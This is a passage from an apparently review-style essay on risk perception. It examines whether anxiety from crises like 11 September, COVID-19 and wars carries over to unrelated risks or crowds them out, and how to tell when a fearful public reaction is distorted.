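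The correlation between distance from the site and estimated risk was −0.10 for terror risks and −0.03 for routine ones. The correlation for terror risks is weak, and it came from men, adults, white people and Republicans. Women, teenagers and other groups gave similar estimates wherever they lived. On average, people near the site rated terror risks about 9 percentage points higher than people farther away did, and routine risks about 2 points higher. But the standard error for routine risks was nearly 3 points, so the survey is compatible with either no spillover or one nearly as large as the effect on terror risks.

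The survey has another limitation as a test of whether fear spreads. People near New York did not report stronger emotions than people elsewhere, so it did not compare a frightened group with a calm one. Everyone had also just done an exercise meant to make them angry, afraid or sad, which might have masked differences between places.

Still, the result counts against the simple idea that people close to a disaster start to see danger everywhere. Living near the site of a terrorist attack is some reason to expect another attack, but not to expect flu. The estimates fit that reasoning fairly well, as the fracking results did.

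The survey also provides mixed evidence that emotion explains who worries. Lerner and colleagues attributed 60 to 80% of the gap between men's and women's risk estimates to differences in emotion. But Fischhoff and colleagues found that sex did not predict the fear, anger or sadness that respondents reported after the exercise. The two papers probably measured emotion differently, and their disagreement shows how much results can depend on when and how researchers ask people what they feel.

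About two-thirds of the sample answered the questions again at the end of 2002, after a year without another major attack in the United States, and their estimates of the terror risks had fallen a lot. In *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) found that people's judgements had changed in line with the experiences they reported, as one would expect if they were learning. People also remembered their November 2001 estimates as lower than they had been. Researchers who want to know how afraid the public was during a past scare therefore need surveys from the time, because people's memories will probably understate the fear.

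### Retesting the theory

Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001) is one of the most cited papers in this field, but for two decades nobody seems to have published a direct replication. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of the 2001 paper's four studies with 780 Americans recruited online. It was a registered report, so reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data, which makes failed predictions hard to hide.

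Participants reported how fearful, angry and happy they generally were. They then rated their chances of experiencing 23 events, compared with those of other people of their age and sex, on a scale from −4 to 4. The table gives the change in optimism, in points on that scale, for each one-point increase in an emotion score, holding the other two emotions constant. The emotion scales have different lengths, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across a row.

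| Events | Fear | Anger | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 events | −0.21 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Good events | −0.19 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Bad events | −0.22 | −0.20 | 0.28 |
| Ambiguous events | −0.36 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Unambiguous events | −0.14 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.33 |

As the theory predicts, fearful people were more pessimistic about every kind of event, and angry people were more optimistic overall. But angry people were more optimistic only about good events, such as winning an award or doubling their income. They were more pessimistic than others about bad events, such as cancer or a car accident, just as fearful people were. The theory's most distinctive prediction, that angry people are more optimistic, therefore failed for bad events, which are the ones that risk perception concerns and that matter most for the reception of new technology.

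Angry people also tended to be fearful (the two traits correlated at 0.54). Before the researchers separated the emotions statistically, angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall. Thus, even if anger alone makes people feel safer, an angry public is probably also afraid, and its anger may not calm it much.

Other predictions also failed. Participants chose between a safe and a risky programme for fighting a pandemic, and fearful people were no more likely than others to prefer the safe one. Lu and colleagues also studied hope, which the theory groups with fear because both involve uncertainty and little control. Hopeful people were more optimistic even about ambiguous events, although Lu and colleagues had expected the opposite based on the theory. Chambers (2024), who handled the paper's peer review, reasonably summarised the outcome as "mixed evidence".

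The replication has a more basic limitation on the question of timing, because it measured personality rather than a change in mood. The original paper's fourth study did induce emotions, but Lu and colleagues left replicating it for later work, preferably in a laboratory.

Reviews of the wider literature don't settle whether anxiety carries over to unrelated risks. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute write in *The influence of fear on risk taking* that fear and anxiety are commonly found to make people take fewer risks. They pooled 136 effect sizes from 9,544 participants, but combined experiments that induced fear with studies of people who were already anxious, including psychiatric patients. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis limited to incidental emotions, which found that anger increased the preference for risky options but no evidence of an effect of fear. Both reviews are also mostly about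 willingness to take risks, and a frightened person may refuse a gamble without thinking that the odds have got worse.

### Footage of the beef scare

Most experiments on carry-over use film scenes or writing exercises meant to provoke a single emotion, but a real crisis provokes several at once. In *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024) compared a film scene of this kind with footage of a real crisis, the BSE beef scare. They randomly assigned 186 students at the University of Nottingham to watch a frightening scene from *The Shining*, news and documentary footage of the scare, or a wildlife film about the Great Barrier Reef. The experiment took place before the COVID-19 pandemic, when BSE was not prominent in the news.

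The students then made choices that revealed how much two lotteries were worth to them. Each lottery paid £12 or nothing, depending on the colour of a disc drawn from a bag. In one, students saw that half the discs were of each colour. In the other, they did not know the proportions. A lower value means more caution. The differences from the wildlife group were as follows:

| | Known odds | Unknown odds |
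|---|---|---|
| *The Shining*, all students | −£0.16 | −£0.42 |
| BSE footage, all students | −£0.48 | −£0.59 |
| BSE footage, men | −£0.91 | −£1.18 |
| BSE footage, women | −£0.10 | −£0.11 |

Neither difference for *The Shining* was statistically significant in the full sample, so the standard method did not produce its usual result. The BSE footage had a larger effect, but it was significant at the usual 5% level only when the odds were unknown. This effect appeared only in men. Earlier studies had also found differences between the sexes, so this was not entirely unexpected, but the 86 men were spread over three groups, and the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

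This experiment comes closest to the situation in 1996, and it partly supports the premise. Images of a food scare made some people more cautious about something unrelated to food. The effect was larger when the odds were unknown, as they usually are with a new technology.

But fear doesn't seem to have been the cause. *The Shining* raised reported fear by 2.2 points on a nine-point scale, more than twice as much as the BSE footage did, yet it affected choices less. Masters and colleagues also measured disgust, anger and many other feelings, and found no reliable link between any of them and how students who watched the BSE footage valued the lotteries. Men and women reported broadly similar emotions, but only the men changed their behaviour. Self-reports may be too crude to detect the feelings responsible. Or the footage may have worked partly through ideas, for example by reminding students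 that a danger can be invisible. In that case, some of what psychologists call emotional carry-over may be closer to learning.

### Minutes of mood and months of unease

A mood induced in a laboratory lasts minutes, and researchers usually measure its effect straight away. A pandemic or a food scare can last for months or years. Carry-over could be stronger over that time because the news keeps renewing the fear. But people also get used to bad news, and one large worry may leave them less concerned about other risks. Researchers can't learn from an hour-long experiment which of these effects would be stronger.

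Carry-over may also be weaker in a real crisis, when most people know why they feel bad. In a 1983 telephone survey, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that people were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days than on sunny ones, but that the difference disappeared if the interviewer first mentioned the weather. Once people had noticed a source for their mood, they apparently stopped using that mood to judge their lives. Because naming a feeling can weaken its effect, Masters and colleagues waited until after the lotteries to ask students how the films had made them feel.

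Anxiety might carry over to unrelated risks more strongly when people can't trace it to any one cause. This is difficult to test because that kind of anxiety is also the hardest to measure.

Most of these experiments asked about familiar dangers, such as accidents and disease, or about simple gambles. Efendic and colleagues asked about technologies, but none were new. Mood might matter more for a technology that people know little about, but this is a guess based on one small experiment, the lottery with unknown odds.

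The first premise is fairly well supported for individuals over a few minutes. A bad mood can make unrelated risks seem greater, though the effect is often small, does not appear in every experiment, and may not depend on fear in particular. For whole societies over months or years, the premise is plausible but largely untested, and the best survey evidence, collected after 11 September, shows no clear sign of it. Anyone explaining why a country turned against a new technology therefore can't simply assume that people were anxious and that their anxiety carried over to it.

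## Whether anxiety crowds out new worries

The main alternative to carry-over is the idea that people can only worry so much, so someone preoccupied with a pandemic would have little concern left for a new technology. Psychologists call this the "finite pool of worry".

The idea grew out of a 1991 theory of coping by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who proposed that people have a limited but renewable stock of emotional resources for dealing with events. Someone expecting two pieces of bad news would therefore rather hear them on different days. The psychologist Elke Weber applied a similar idea to environmental concern in 1997, and later to climate change. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, she attributes dips in public concern about the climate to the attacks of September 2001 and the economic collapse of 2008. "We only have so much attention and worry to go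 around," she says.

Attention, worry and perceived risk can change separately. During a pandemic, people might stop reading about climate change (less attention), read as much as before but feel less troubled by it (less worry), or decide that it is less likely or less harmful than they had thought (lower perceived risk). Researchers have tested all three under the same name, which is partly why their results seem to conflict.

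### Attention during the pandemic

The evidence for a limit on attention is fairly good. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used surveys, news and Twitter to track attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China during the COVID-19 pandemic. As people became more worried about the virus, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. In an earlier poster, Sisco (2020) reported that attention to terrorism also fell.

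Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, examined about 124 million British tweets. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of them in the year before March 2020, and in 0.064% from March to August 2020. Only 1.5% of tweets in the later period contained "covid", too few to have halved climate's share just by adding to the total. But lockdowns had made mass climate protests like those of 2019 impossible, which probably gave people less to tweet about.

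Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found a similar pattern in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*. On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), those tweets also expressed less fear and anger. A later paper, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), found that this link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

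The calmer tone could mean that individuals worried less, as the headline about "less public concern" implies, or that the most worried people had switched to tweeting about the virus. Researchers need to question the same people before and during a crisis to tell which explanation is right.

### Worry and judged risk during the pandemic

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. On four of five questions about whether climate change was real and caused by humans, respondents became very slightly more convinced.

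The researchers also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% climate change. For the world, 33% chose COVID-19 and 55% climate change.

The pandemic may have reduced concern, with the climate protests and Australian wildfires between the two surveys offsetting the drop. Evensen and colleagues found little sign of this, since people who had heard of those events did not change their views more than others. A more important limitation is that the main questions asked how serious and how real people thought climate change was, not how they felt about it. The survey is therefore better evidence about judged risk than about worry. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) examined worry using a long-running German household survey, and found that Germans became more concerned about health and the economy during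 the pandemic but no less concerned about the climate and environment.

*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) did find a decline for a more everyday danger, smog. It compared 508 residents of Nanjing, China, surveyed in 2018 and 2019, with 500 surveyed in 2022. The later group thought smog less dangerous to their health. They had also breathed less of it and had more trust in the government's ability to control it, but neither change explained the difference statistically.

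The evidence from Nanjing is weaker than the British evidence because different people took part each time, and the first group answered face to face while the second answered online. The later group was also more willing to accept smog at every concentration the researchers described. People may have deliberately given smog a lower priority while a virus was spreading, rather than reached a limit on how much they could worry about.

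Liu and colleagues also cite the World Risk Poll, which asks people around the world to name the greatest risk to their safety in daily life. Between 2019 and 2021, the share naming pollution fell from 0.62% to 0.38%, while the share naming a health risk rose from about 15% to 20%. But each person could name only one risk, so a rise in one answer's share had to lower the combined share of the others. Such a question would seem to show a finite pool of worry even if people's capacity for worry had no limit.

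### Wars

War should be a severe test of whether anxiety crowds out other worries, since few things leave less room for them. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in government-controlled Ukraine in September and October 2023. Respondents rated how much the war had changed their lives, from 0 to 10, and said how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years.

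The people whose lives had changed most worried most about the weather, the opposite of what we would expect if worry were finite. Of those who rated the change in their lives at 10, 56% were highly worried, compared with 40% of those who answered 6 to 9 and 44% of those who answered 5 or less. After adjustment for age, sex, region and whether people lived in a town, the odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times as great in the most affected group as in the least affected. The middle group did not differ significantly from the least affected. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest there may be a threshold, so that only a severe crisis makes people more alert to other dangers.

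A simpler explanation is that some people worry more than others about everything. Ogunbode, Player and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, surveyed 400 people aged 18 to 25 in the UK. Those with more climate anxiety also tended to be more anxious about money and health (both correlations 0.36), and to worry more about COVID-19 (0.30) and the war in Ukraine (0.16). *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* also found that people who were more emotionally affected by the pandemic saw greater risks from climate change.

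Such correlations can't show what happens when one person's worries increase. The Ukrainian survey can't show this either, because it has no answers from before the war. Respondents may also have confused climate change with environmental damage from the war, such as that caused by the destruction of the Kakhovka dam a few months before the survey.

*Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) compared surveys from January 2022, just before the invasion, with surveys from the following autumn in all 27 EU member states. Fear of climate change rose in 19 countries, stayed the same in eight and fell in none. The very hot summer between the surveys may explain the rise. Fear rose slightly less in countries nearer the war, as one would expect if the war crowded out a little of it.

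The clearest decline was in Israel. Hamama-Raz and Shinan-Altman (2024), in *Does Climate Change Worry Decrease during Armed Conflicts?*, questioned 202 Israelis in June 2022 and again in March 2024, about six months after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. On five-point scales, their average worry about climate change fell from 2.50 to 2.24 and their appraisal of its risks from 3.18 to 2.97. They did as much for the environment as before, for example by using public transport.

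Because the same people answered twice, differences in temperament can't explain the fall. But nearly two years passed between the surveys, half the participants dropped out, and the study had no comparison group in a country at peace. About a third of the participants knew someone who had been killed, injured or taken hostage, or had left their homes in an evacuation. They were not significantly less worried about the climate than the rest. If the war had used up people's capacity for worry, one might expect it to have used up more of theirs, unless everyone in the country was already preoccupied.

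### Worries about money

Economic worries seem to displace environmental ones more than fear of disease does. Evensen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people expressed more doubt about the reality or severity of climate change after the 2008 recession. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, studied 31 European countries from 2012 to 2019 using the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model how species compete or prey on each other. Growing economic concern often reduced environmental concern, but growing environmental concern often increased economic concern.

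Sotis infers that carry-over and crowding out can both occur between the same two worries, depending on which one grows. She suggests a "pyramid of worries", with basic ones such as the economy at the bottom and the environment at the top. The worries at the bottom tend to displace those above them.

In an Austrian survey from May 2020, people's willingness to make sacrifices for the environment was also more closely related to worry about the pandemic's economic effects than to worry about infection (*Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the willingness to sacrifice*). The least willing were those who worried a great deal about the economic effects and those who did not worry about them at all. But this is only weak evidence for a finite pool of worry, since people who expect to lose their jobs have less to sacrifice, however much they worry about the environment.

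### Stress and an unfamiliar chemical

Most of these studies test whether a new crisis displaces an old worry. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which would make it hard to displace. A technology launched during a crisis has no such place in the pool, because people are already anxious but have not yet started to worry about the technology.

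An experiment on triclosan, an antibacterial chemical in everyday products, comes closer to that situation because 138 of its 146 participants had never heard of the chemical. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) recruited the participants at the University of Konstanz in Germany and analysed the results for 141 of them in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*.

The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to a stressful task. These participants gave a short speech, as if applying for a job, to two interviewers in white coats who showed no emotion. They then counted down from a four-digit number in steps of 17, starting again after any mistake. The control group wrote notes about a job and silently counted down in ones.

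Everyone then rated their concern about triclosan from 0 to 100 and spent 18 minutes reading six articles about it, from sources including Greenpeace and a cosmetics trade association. Afterwards, they wrote a message to inform another person about triclosan and rated their concern again. Average concern rose by 23 points in the control group but only 11 in the stressed group. The control group started out less concerned but finished more concerned, at 50 compared with 44.

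Popovic and colleagues describe the change with a simple model:

C − C₀ = α(s − C₀)

Here C₀ is a person's concern before reading the articles and C is their concern afterwards, both divided by 100. The signal, s, is the share of non-neutral statements in the articles that are negative. The influence factor, α, measures how far the reader moves towards the signal, from 0 for a reader who ignores the articles to 1 for one who adopts their view completely. The articles were mostly negative, with an s of 0.81.

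| | Control group | Stressed group |
|---|---|---|
| Initial concern, C₀ | 0.264 | 0.326 |
| Distance to the articles, s − C₀ | 0.546 | 0.484 |
| Influence, α | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Calculated change, α(s − C₀) | 0.235 | 0.111 |
| Observed change | 0.234 | 0.113 |

The researchers calculated α from the same averages, so the close match does not confirm the model. But the model helps explain why the groups differed. The stressed group started nearer to the articles' view, so it had less distance to move. If it had been as open to influence as the control group, with an α of 0.43, its concern would still have risen by about 21 points. Its higher starting point therefore accounts for only about 3 points of the 12-point difference, and the articles' weaker influence on it accounts for the rest.

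The stressed group also passed on a milder warning. Negative statements made up 37% of its messages, compared with 43% of the control group's. In the model, this difference would have had little effect on the next person. Excluding neutral statements, the signal was about 0.73 for the stressed group and 0.77 for the control group. For a reader with an initial concern of 0.30 and an α of 0.43, concern would rise by about 18 points after the stressed group's average message and 20 after the control group's.

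The stressed group reacted less to the articles, but people who said they felt more stressed were more concerned about triclosan, both before and after reading. Popovic and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the feeling of stress from cortisol, a hormone released under stress. Participants mostly stopped feeling stressed soon after the task, but their cortisol stayed high, and those whose cortisol rose most became less concerned by the articles. The researchers suspect that the body calms itself after a threat by turning attention away from bad news. This would have much the same effect as a finite pool of worry, but for a different reason.

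The stressful task had nothing to do with triclosan, so the experiment is relevant to anxiety from an unrelated source. The researchers think people might become more alert to bad news if the risk itself caused the stress, as in an epidemic.

It is harder to say whether the result applies to anxiety that lasts a year, since the experiment took about 90 minutes. Participants also completed a questionnaire about stress in their lives, which is closer to long-lasting anxiety, but their scores made no difference to how they responded to triclosan.

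### When each effect should win

Carry-over and crowding out can happen together because crowding out mostly affects whether people notice a technology and take in news about it, while carry-over affects how risky the technology seems once they think about it.

Crowding out should be stronger early in a sudden crisis, when one subject fills the news, and when people fear for their income and the technology seems minor beside that. Seta, Haire and Seta (2023), in *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events*, found that people felt worse about one very bad event than about the same event combined with a mildly bad one. A small new worry may therefore add nothing to a large existing one, or even lessen it.

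Carry-over should be stronger late in a long crisis, when people are still uneasy but have begun to pay attention to other things. The link between COVID-19 and the tone of climate tweets weakened after 2020, which suggests that crowding out fades as a crisis continues. Carry-over should also be stronger when people can't ignore the technology, for example because it is in their food or their employer has adopted it.

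In the triclosan model, carry-over would raise initial concern, C₀, and crowding out would reduce the influence of news, α. Which effect is stronger depends on the news people hear. With the experiment's figures, the stressed and control groups would end up equally concerned if s were about 0.50. The stressed group would be more concerned than the control group if most of the coverage were favourable, and less concerned if most of it were negative. An anxious public might therefore be unusually wary of a technology that gets favourable coverage and unusually slow to react to one that gets negative coverage.

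This is an illustration, not a forecast. The groups' initial concern did not differ significantly, and α might change with the tone of the news. Popovic and colleagues think reassuring articles might influence stressed people more than calm people.

### A technology launched in a crisis

The two effects lead to different predictions about a technology launched during a crisis. If carry-over is stronger, people who have heard of the technology should think it riskier than they would have in a calm year, and their concern should fall as the crisis passes, even if they learn nothing new about it. If crowding out is stronger, many people should have no opinion of the technology, and early reports of harm should have little effect. Concern should then rise as the crisis passes and people have attention to spare.

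The period after the crisis is therefore more informative than the launch, but concern may also rise then because more people use the technology or because it has started to cause accidents. A fairer test would compare countries that adopted the technology at the same time but came out of the crisis at different times. Researchers would also need to ask separately whether people had heard of the technology, how much they worried about it and how likely they thought it was to cause harm. If fewer people noticed it but those who did judged it more harshly, the average level of concern might not change.

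## When a fearful reaction counts as distorted

Carry-over and crowding out both affect how much people worry, but neither implies that they worry the wrong amount. The third premise is that the collective reaction exceeds what the evidence warranted, so testing it requires a way to tell an excessive reaction from a reasonable one.

The social amplification framework seems to rule out calling a fearful reaction distorted, since Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk to compare with a distorted one. They deny it because a technical assessment that counts deaths leaves out other harms people care about, such as lost confidence in institutions, so a public outcry can correct the assessment. Yet in their 1988 paper they also warn that mental shortcuts can cause "distortions and errors", and that the public's indifference to some hazards may lead to "underestimation". According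 to the James Hutton Institute, Rip asked whether the framework involved value judgements or described miscalculations.

Judging whether a fearful reaction is distorted requires separating beliefs from values. People can reasonably disagree about whether a radioactive leak is worse than a mining accident that kills the same number. But if they disagree about how many people the leak killed, at least one of them is wrong. A reaction can also fail by the standards of the people who demanded it. After Three Mile Island, according to Kasperson and colleagues, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest phases of operation. Unless the checks found enough faults to offset the added risk, they made reactors more dangerous.

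### Experts, hindsight and a calmer year

Expert estimates are an imperfect standard for judging how distorted a reaction is. They are available at the time, and experts usually know more than the public, but they can be wrong. In October 1924 five workers died after making a lead additive for petrol at a refinery in New Jersey, and New York City banned leaded petrol. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for prohibiting the fuel, though it asked for more research. Judged by that finding, Americans who kept worrying were overreacting. Later research showed that even low levels of lead harm children's brains, and the United States finished removing it from fuel for road vehicles in 1996.

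Other people also influence experts' estimates of risk. In *Expert risk perceptions and the social amplification of risk*, Urquhart, Potter and colleagues (2017) found that social relations influenced the judgements of experts on tree pests and diseases such as ash dieback, and that these experts took account of the concern they attributed to the public. If experts raise their estimates because they think people are worried, the gap between expert and public opinion will understate how much society has amplified the risk.

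Judging fearful reactions by later evidence would vindicate the Americans who worried about lead, but it would also hold people to information they did not have. For example, people near Three Mile Island feared that a hydrogen bubble would explode. Engineers later concluded that it could not have, because there was too little oxygen. In hindsight, a family that left town overreacted, but leaving was sensible given what they had heard.

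Hindsight is especially misleading about small risks. If 100 new foods each have a 1% chance of being harmful, about 99 will turn out to be safe. Someone judging by hindsight would call any caution about those 99 distorted, even caution suited to a 1% risk. With enough cases, a researcher could check whether the things people rated at 1% proved harmful about 1% of the time, but there are too few major new technologies to do this.

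When the question is whether timing distorted a reaction, a better standard is how people would have reacted to the same technology, with the same evidence, in a calmer period. This standard doesn't require knowing the true risk. The dread and unfamiliarity that Slovic describes would affect the reaction in both periods, so comparing the two reactions isolates the effect of the anxious period. The comparison can't show whether people were too afraid overall, since the calmer reaction might also have been wrong.

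Comparing the public's reaction with how it would react in a calmer period is misleading when a scare has taught people something. Suppose they learn that a regulator hid evidence about one product, and become warier of the next product it approves. They would have been less wary without that discovery, but their extra caution isn't a mistake. Justified learning doesn't count as distortion, so the comparison should be with people who are calm but know everything the anxious public has learned. Any worry beyond what those people would feel is distortion.

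### How much a scandal justifies

An example with invented numbers shows that justified learning can be large. Suppose a food regulator is reliable with probability 0.9 and unreliable with probability 0.1. In a given period, a scandal has probability 0.05 if the regulator is reliable and 0.5 if it is unreliable. Then a scandal happens. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the regulator is unreliable:

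(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 0.53

Now the regulator approves a new food that has nothing to do with the scandal. The chance that such a food is harmful is 0.1% under a reliable regulator and 2% under an unreliable one. A reasonable estimate weights these figures by the chance that each kind of regulator is in charge:

- Before the scandal: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%
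- After the scandal: 0.47 × 0.1% + 0.53 × 2% ≈ 1.1%

The estimate has nearly quadrupled, although nothing about the food has changed. An observer who knew only about the food might call this panic.

The same method gives reasonable estimates for other histories if, for a given type of regulator, each period's news is independent of the previous period's.

| What people have seen | Chance the regulator is unreliable | Chance the food is harmful |
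|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 0.29% |
| One period without a scandal | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| One scandal | 53% | 1.1% |
| Scandals in two periods | 92% | 1.8% |

The calculation also limits how large a reaction a scandal can justify. If shoppers' average estimate rises from 0.29% to 3%, one scandal justifies about 0.8 percentage points of that rise, and the other 1.9 need another explanation. Even certainty that the regulator was unreliable would not by itself justify an estimate above 2%.

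The result depends heavily on how much a scandal reveals about the regulator. In a nervous year, newspapers may report so many minor failings that even a reliable regulator has a 40% chance of a scandal. One scandal then raises the chance of unreliability only from 10% to 12%, and the estimate for the food from 0.29% to 0.33%. An anxious period can therefore make each scandal weaker evidence, and people who react to each one as strongly as before are overreacting.

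The lesson must also concern the institution responsible for the new product. Shoppers could learn something from Britain's beef scandal about official assurances on genetically modified food, but hardly anything about mobile phones.

Surveys suggest that people use trust in this way. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* reports that members of the public with the most trust in the health department saw less health risk from manufactured nanomaterials, which are engineered at a very small scale, than those with the least. This was true for most products in the survey, but not for pesticides. The finding fits the regulator example, but another explanation might be that people who are gloomy in general both distrust officials and fear new materials.

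### Estimating carry-over by comparison

Researchers can estimate carry-over from the general mood by looking at how people's worry about something else changed, since they cannot observe the same year without its anxiety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that during an anxious year worry about a new technology rises by 15 points on a 100-point scale, while worry about an old, unchanged technology rises by 4 points. If only the general mood could have caused the 4-point rise, then that rise measures carry-over.

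This resembles a method that economists call difference-in-differences. They usually subtract the change in a comparison group because they are interested in what remains. Here the change in the comparison is itself of interest, because it estimates the effect of mood. It equals carry-over only under several assumptions:

- People learned nothing that year that bears on the old technology, including anything about a regulator responsible for both technologies.
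- Worry about the old technology would have stayed level in a calm year.
- The crisis did not crowd out some of the worry about the old technology.
- The new technology did not change how people saw the old one, whether because the two seemed alike or because they seemed different.
- The surveys put the same questions to comparable people, and few respondents were already near the top of the scale.

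If mood affects both equally, carry-over also accounts for 4 of the 15 points for the new technology. But mood may affect worry about the new technology more, since the effect in the experiment with footage of the beef scare was somewhat larger when the odds were unknown. If mood adds one and a half times as much worry about an unfamiliar technology, carry-over accounts for 6 of the 15 points.

If the other assumptions are wrong, the 4-point estimate of carry-over could be too high or too low. If 3 of the 4 points came from something people learned about a regulator that oversees both technologies, only 1 point would be carry-over. If crowding out removed 2 points of worry about the old technology, carry-over would be 6 points.

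Choosing an old technology to compare with the new one involves a trade-off. An old food additive seems a natural comparison for a new one because mood probably affects worry about both in much the same way, but a scandal about the food regulator would justify more worry about both. Lifts avoid that problem because they have a different regulator, but people may be so used to them that mood hardly affects how they see them. Researchers would do better to use several comparisons. If worry about three unrelated technologies rose by 3, 4 and 5 points, that would suggest a general mood, while rises of 0, 0 and 12 would suggest that people had learned something about one of them.

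The survey after 11 September is a real but imprecise example, because it compared places rather than years and used routine risks such as flu in place of an old technology. People near the World Trade Center rated routine risks slightly higher than people elsewhere did. Under this method, that would count as carry-over, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The comparison estimates only the part of the distortion that comes from a general mood, so the remaining 11 points in the invented example are not necessarily justified. They might include sound lessons, false rumours, the effects of a campaign, or fear of the technology itself that would have grown in any year.

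### Whether public fear deserves a say

Even with perfect data, people would disagree about which reactions are justified. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to its likelihood. Someone might pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. That is very cautious, since the expected loss is only 90 cents, but it could be a matter of taste. If the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss, where the expected loss is less than a cent, they are ignoring probability, which a taste for caution doesn't explain.

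Sunstein gives the example of an agency deciding whether to require labels on genetically modified food. The agency's experts consider the risk insignificant, but the issue provokes strong emotions. He worries that the public's neglect of probability will lead governments to regulate tiny risks at great expense. He therefore favours laws that require agencies to show that a risk is significant, or that a rule's benefits outweigh its costs. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he also proposed giving more power over such decisions to experts insulated from politics.

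If Sunstein is right, frightening years should make people less sensitive to probability, which would count as distortion under the calm-period standard. But he makes an exception for harms to which nobody can assign a probability, where he says people might do well to focus on the worst case. People judging gene technology in its early years were arguably in that position.

Slovic objects that ordinary people's judgements of risk contain values that expert estimates omit. The 1988 paper he co-wrote with Kasperson and others says that some lay judgements express "legitimate concern" about things the technical concept of risk neglects, such as fairness and whether people chose the risk. Suppose two factories are each expected to cause one death every ten years. One endangers well-paid workers who know the risk, and the other endangers neighbours whom nobody consulted. Someone can object more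 strongly to the second factory without misjudging the probability of a death.

Sunstein accepts that ordinary people sometimes rationally care about values that experts ignore, but he doesn't think this justifies neglecting probability. He is right about money spent to reduce a risk, but his argument is less convincing for food labels. A person who wants to choose what they eat has the same reason to want a label whether the danger is one in a thousand or one in a million.

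The philosopher Sabine Roeser goes further in defending emotions. According to *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?*, a review of her work, she rejects both the "technocrats", who leave risk to experts and numbers, and the "populists", who consider public feeling irrational but want governments to follow it. She thinks risk decisions should respect values such as fairness and autonomy, and that democracy requires public debate.

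Slovic's and Roeser's arguments defend integral emotion much better than incidental emotion. Anger that a company exposed people without their consent can be a response to something real about the company's product, while incidental fear comes from something unrelated to it. One can therefore accept their arguments and still call it a distortion when incidental fear carries over into judgments about the product.

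In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, the law professor Dan Kahan disputes Sunstein's idea that emotion is a crude substitute for calculation. He argues that emotion helps people see which view of a risk fits their values. Egalitarians, who dislike differences in wealth and status, tend to worry about pollution and nuclear power, because regulating them means condemning the industries responsible. Individualists value free markets and tend to dismiss those risks, but worry that gun control will leave people defenceless.

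Kahan gives evidence that the same frightening event can move people in opposite directions. After news of a school shooting, egalitarians saw guns as more dangerous, while many individualists saw gun control as more dangerous because the law had stopped staff from bringing guns to school. He also describes an experiment on nanotechnology in which about 80% of participants knew little or nothing about the subject, but nearly 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Their feelings strongly influenced those opinions, and the relative influence was greater among people with more information, as he had predicted. If emotion were only a substitute for information, it should have influenced those people less.

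Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, concluded that Sunstein's experts would protect the law from factual errors but also cut it off from the public's ideas about what a good society looks like. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Sunstein replied that cultural influence on factual beliefs is mostly another limit on people's reasoning, and that it is "hardly undemocratic" for officials to ignore errors of fact. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that culture influences experts' assessments too, and that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's assessments.

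One of Kahan's own figures supports Sunstein's position. In one study, 87% of opponents of stricter gun control said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime. This suggests that their commitment did not depend on the facts about crime. If so, a government could respect it and still correct any false beliefs that came with it.

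Kahan's group then spent a decade testing whether cultural influence comes from poor reasoning. They reported that people who were better at deliberate reasoning were more polarised about contested risks. In their best-known experiment, skill with numbers helped people read a table of results, but not when the correct answer went against their politics.

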